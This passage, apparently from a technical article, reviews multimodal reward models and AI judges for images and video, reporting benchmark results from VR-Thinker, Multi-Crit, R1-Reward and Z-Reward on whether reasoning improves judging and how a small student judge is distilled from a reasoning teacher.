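where α sets the weight of the overall verdict. A judge that guesses among "first", "second" and "tie" is right a third of the time. With three separate qualities, it would have to guess four verdicts correctly for full marks, which happens once in 81 attempts. The judge can also earn a bonus when its provisional verdict improves after a new round of reasoning, which encourages it to look for useful frames.

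VR-Thinker scored 82.3% on GenAI-Bench's videos and 80.5% on VideoGen-Reward, another set of generated videos. UnifiedReward-Think, which can't request frames, has the same published scores on both, so requesting more frames brought no visible advantage on these benchmarks over reasoning from the first frames. The benefit may be larger for longer videos, where the first frames leave out more, and the abstract of *VR-Thinker* reports the model's strongest results on longer videos.

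### Rationales that describe what is not there

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can apply one criterion at a time. It has 425 prompts with images, each with two responses, and 1,425 human judgments on criteria such as completeness, logic and freedom from hallucination (invented details). Which of the two responses is better often depends on the criterion.

One of its examples shows how a judge can describe the same photo in incompatible ways. A user asks for a man's approximate age, hair color and hairstyle, and one response adds that he wears "period attire". When OpenAI's o4-mini judged factual accuracy alone, it called the attire a hallucination and preferred the other response, as the human annotators had. When it judged completeness and accuracy in a single prompt, it praised the mention of attire as a contextual cue and preferred that response on both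 criteria. At least one of the two rationales misdescribes the photo, but a reader can't tell which without seeing it.

Learning to reason does not reliably help reward models detect hallucinations. R1-Reward was right on 85.7% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination items. On Multi-Crit's open-ended prompts, it picked the response with fewer hallucinations only 49.7% of the time, which is close to chance and to its base model's 48.2%. Multi-Crit's pairs are harder because Xiong and colleagues removed those on which three strong judges agreed. R1-Reward improved more at telling which response refers more closely to visible details, scoring 60.7% compared with its base model's 51.7%. Training evidently improved its ability to notice when a response cites visual details more than its ability to check whether those details are real.

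### Thinking and separate criteria

Multi-Crit also compares judges with and without long reasoning. InternVL3.5 can run with long reasoning on or off, while Qwen3-VL comes in separately trained Instruct and Thinking versions. The table gives average accuracy on single criteria. "Reasoning problems" covers responses to questions with known answers, such as math and puzzles.

| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning problems, no thinking | Reasoning problems, thinking |
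|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |

Thinking helped both 8B judges on both kinds of prompt. It made little difference to the larger judges, only one of which improved on reasoning problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large judges can already apply the criteria and that more thinking may amplify their biases, but they did not measure bias directly.

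The non-thinking version of the 8B Qwen judge tended to prefer the same response on every criterion. On reasoning problems where criteria conflicted, it gave different verdicts for at least one conflicting pair only 36% of the time, compared with 83% for the Thinking version. The Thinking version judged every criterion correctly on 39% of reasoning problems, compared with 17% for the non-thinking version and roughly 10% for guessing.

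The two Qwen versions differ in training, so the smaller gains from turning on InternVL's thinking are better evidence of what thinking adds. Even these gains may be an underestimate, because the prompt asked for a justification before the verdict even when thinking was off, as in many studies of text judges.

### Reasoning once and keeping the scores

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, trained a large judge to reason about generated images and a smaller one to reproduce its scores without reasoning. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The large judge, or teacher, is a 27B Qwen3.5 model that writes a rationale and then gives a probability for each possible score, which yields an expected score.

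The teacher learned through GRPO with two rewards, one for accurate scores and one for accurate gaps between images:

score reward = 1 − |expected score − human score| / 4,

gap reward = 1 − |expected gap − human gap| / 4.

Suppose people give two images a 4 and a 3, and the teacher's expected scores are 3.8 and 3.2. Each score is off by 0.2 and receives a reward of 0.95. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the reward for the gap is 0.90. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores apart even after their gap matched the human one. Jin and colleagues also trained the teacher's score probabilities directly on the human scores, so it did not have to learn the scale by trial and error.

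The student, a 9B model, sees only the prompt and the image. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing

loss = sum over scores of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

The table shows how often each judge agreed with people's ranking of two images for the same prompt, on Jin and colleagues' own test set. RewardDance is an earlier method, which Jin and colleagues trained using after-the-fact rationales from a larger model.

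| Training | Reasons before scoring | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Human scores only | No | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardDance | No | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Z-Reward teacher's method | Yes | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Z-Reward student's method | No | – | 88.6 |

The student came within a point of the teacher while generating one token per score. It also scored almost five points higher than a 9B judge that had learned to reason on its own and used about 750 tokens per score. A 9B judge trained to reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well as its scores reached 83.1%. Learning a strong reasoner's conclusions apparently helps a small judge more than doing its own reasoning.

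It is less clear how much the teacher's reasoning contributed, because Jin and colleagues did not train a 27B teacher with the same losses but no rationale, or a student from such a teacher. They also report that the teacher's score sometimes depended only weakly on its rationale, which they attribute to training the scores directly. When the human scores of two images differed by more than half a point, even the untrained 27B model ranked them correctly 95.4% of the time, so most of the improvement was on close pairs.

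Skipping the rationale also allows a more direct way to train an image generator. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the training program can calculate how each change would affect the student's score and adjust the generator accordingly. A written rationale interrupts this calculation because it is made of separate words, which can't change gradually.

Professional annotators compared images the generator made before training with images it made after 10,000 training steps, on 400 prompts. They preferred the new image more often than the old one, by 41.3 percentage points. This is evidence of real improvement, which a rising score from the judge used in training would not be. It doesn't show that reasoning was responsible, because Jin and colleagues did not train a generator against a judge without a reasoning teacher.

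### Which visual judgments gain

When judging text, reasoning helps mainly on questions whose answers the judge can check, especially in math. VL-RewardBench's three categories allow a similar comparison for text about images.

| Judge | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, same data as R1-Reward | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 |
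| UnifiedReward | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 |

The gain from reasoning in math does not carry over reliably to images. Both reasoning judges gained most on hallucination, where a judge can check each claim against the image. On reasoning problems, R1-Reward beat the scalar model by 16 points, but UnifiedReward-Think gained less than one point. One possible reason is that a judge that misreads a chart will calculate from the wrong numbers.

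Multi-Crit's results fit the pattern better, since thinking usually helped more on reasoning problems than on open-ended requests. But the two responses to each reasoning problem are either both right or both wrong, so a judge can't choose between them by working out the answer. Thinking must have helped in another way, perhaps by getting the judge to follow each response's steps.

With generated images, where taste matters more, UnifiedReward-Think improved on its starting model by just 1.6 points. On generated video, it gained 5.1 points on GenAI-Bench and 1.2 on VideoGen-Reward. Z-Reward's larger gains don't necessarily contradict the pattern, because its published accuracy combines aesthetics with physical plausibility and match with the prompt, which are easier to check.
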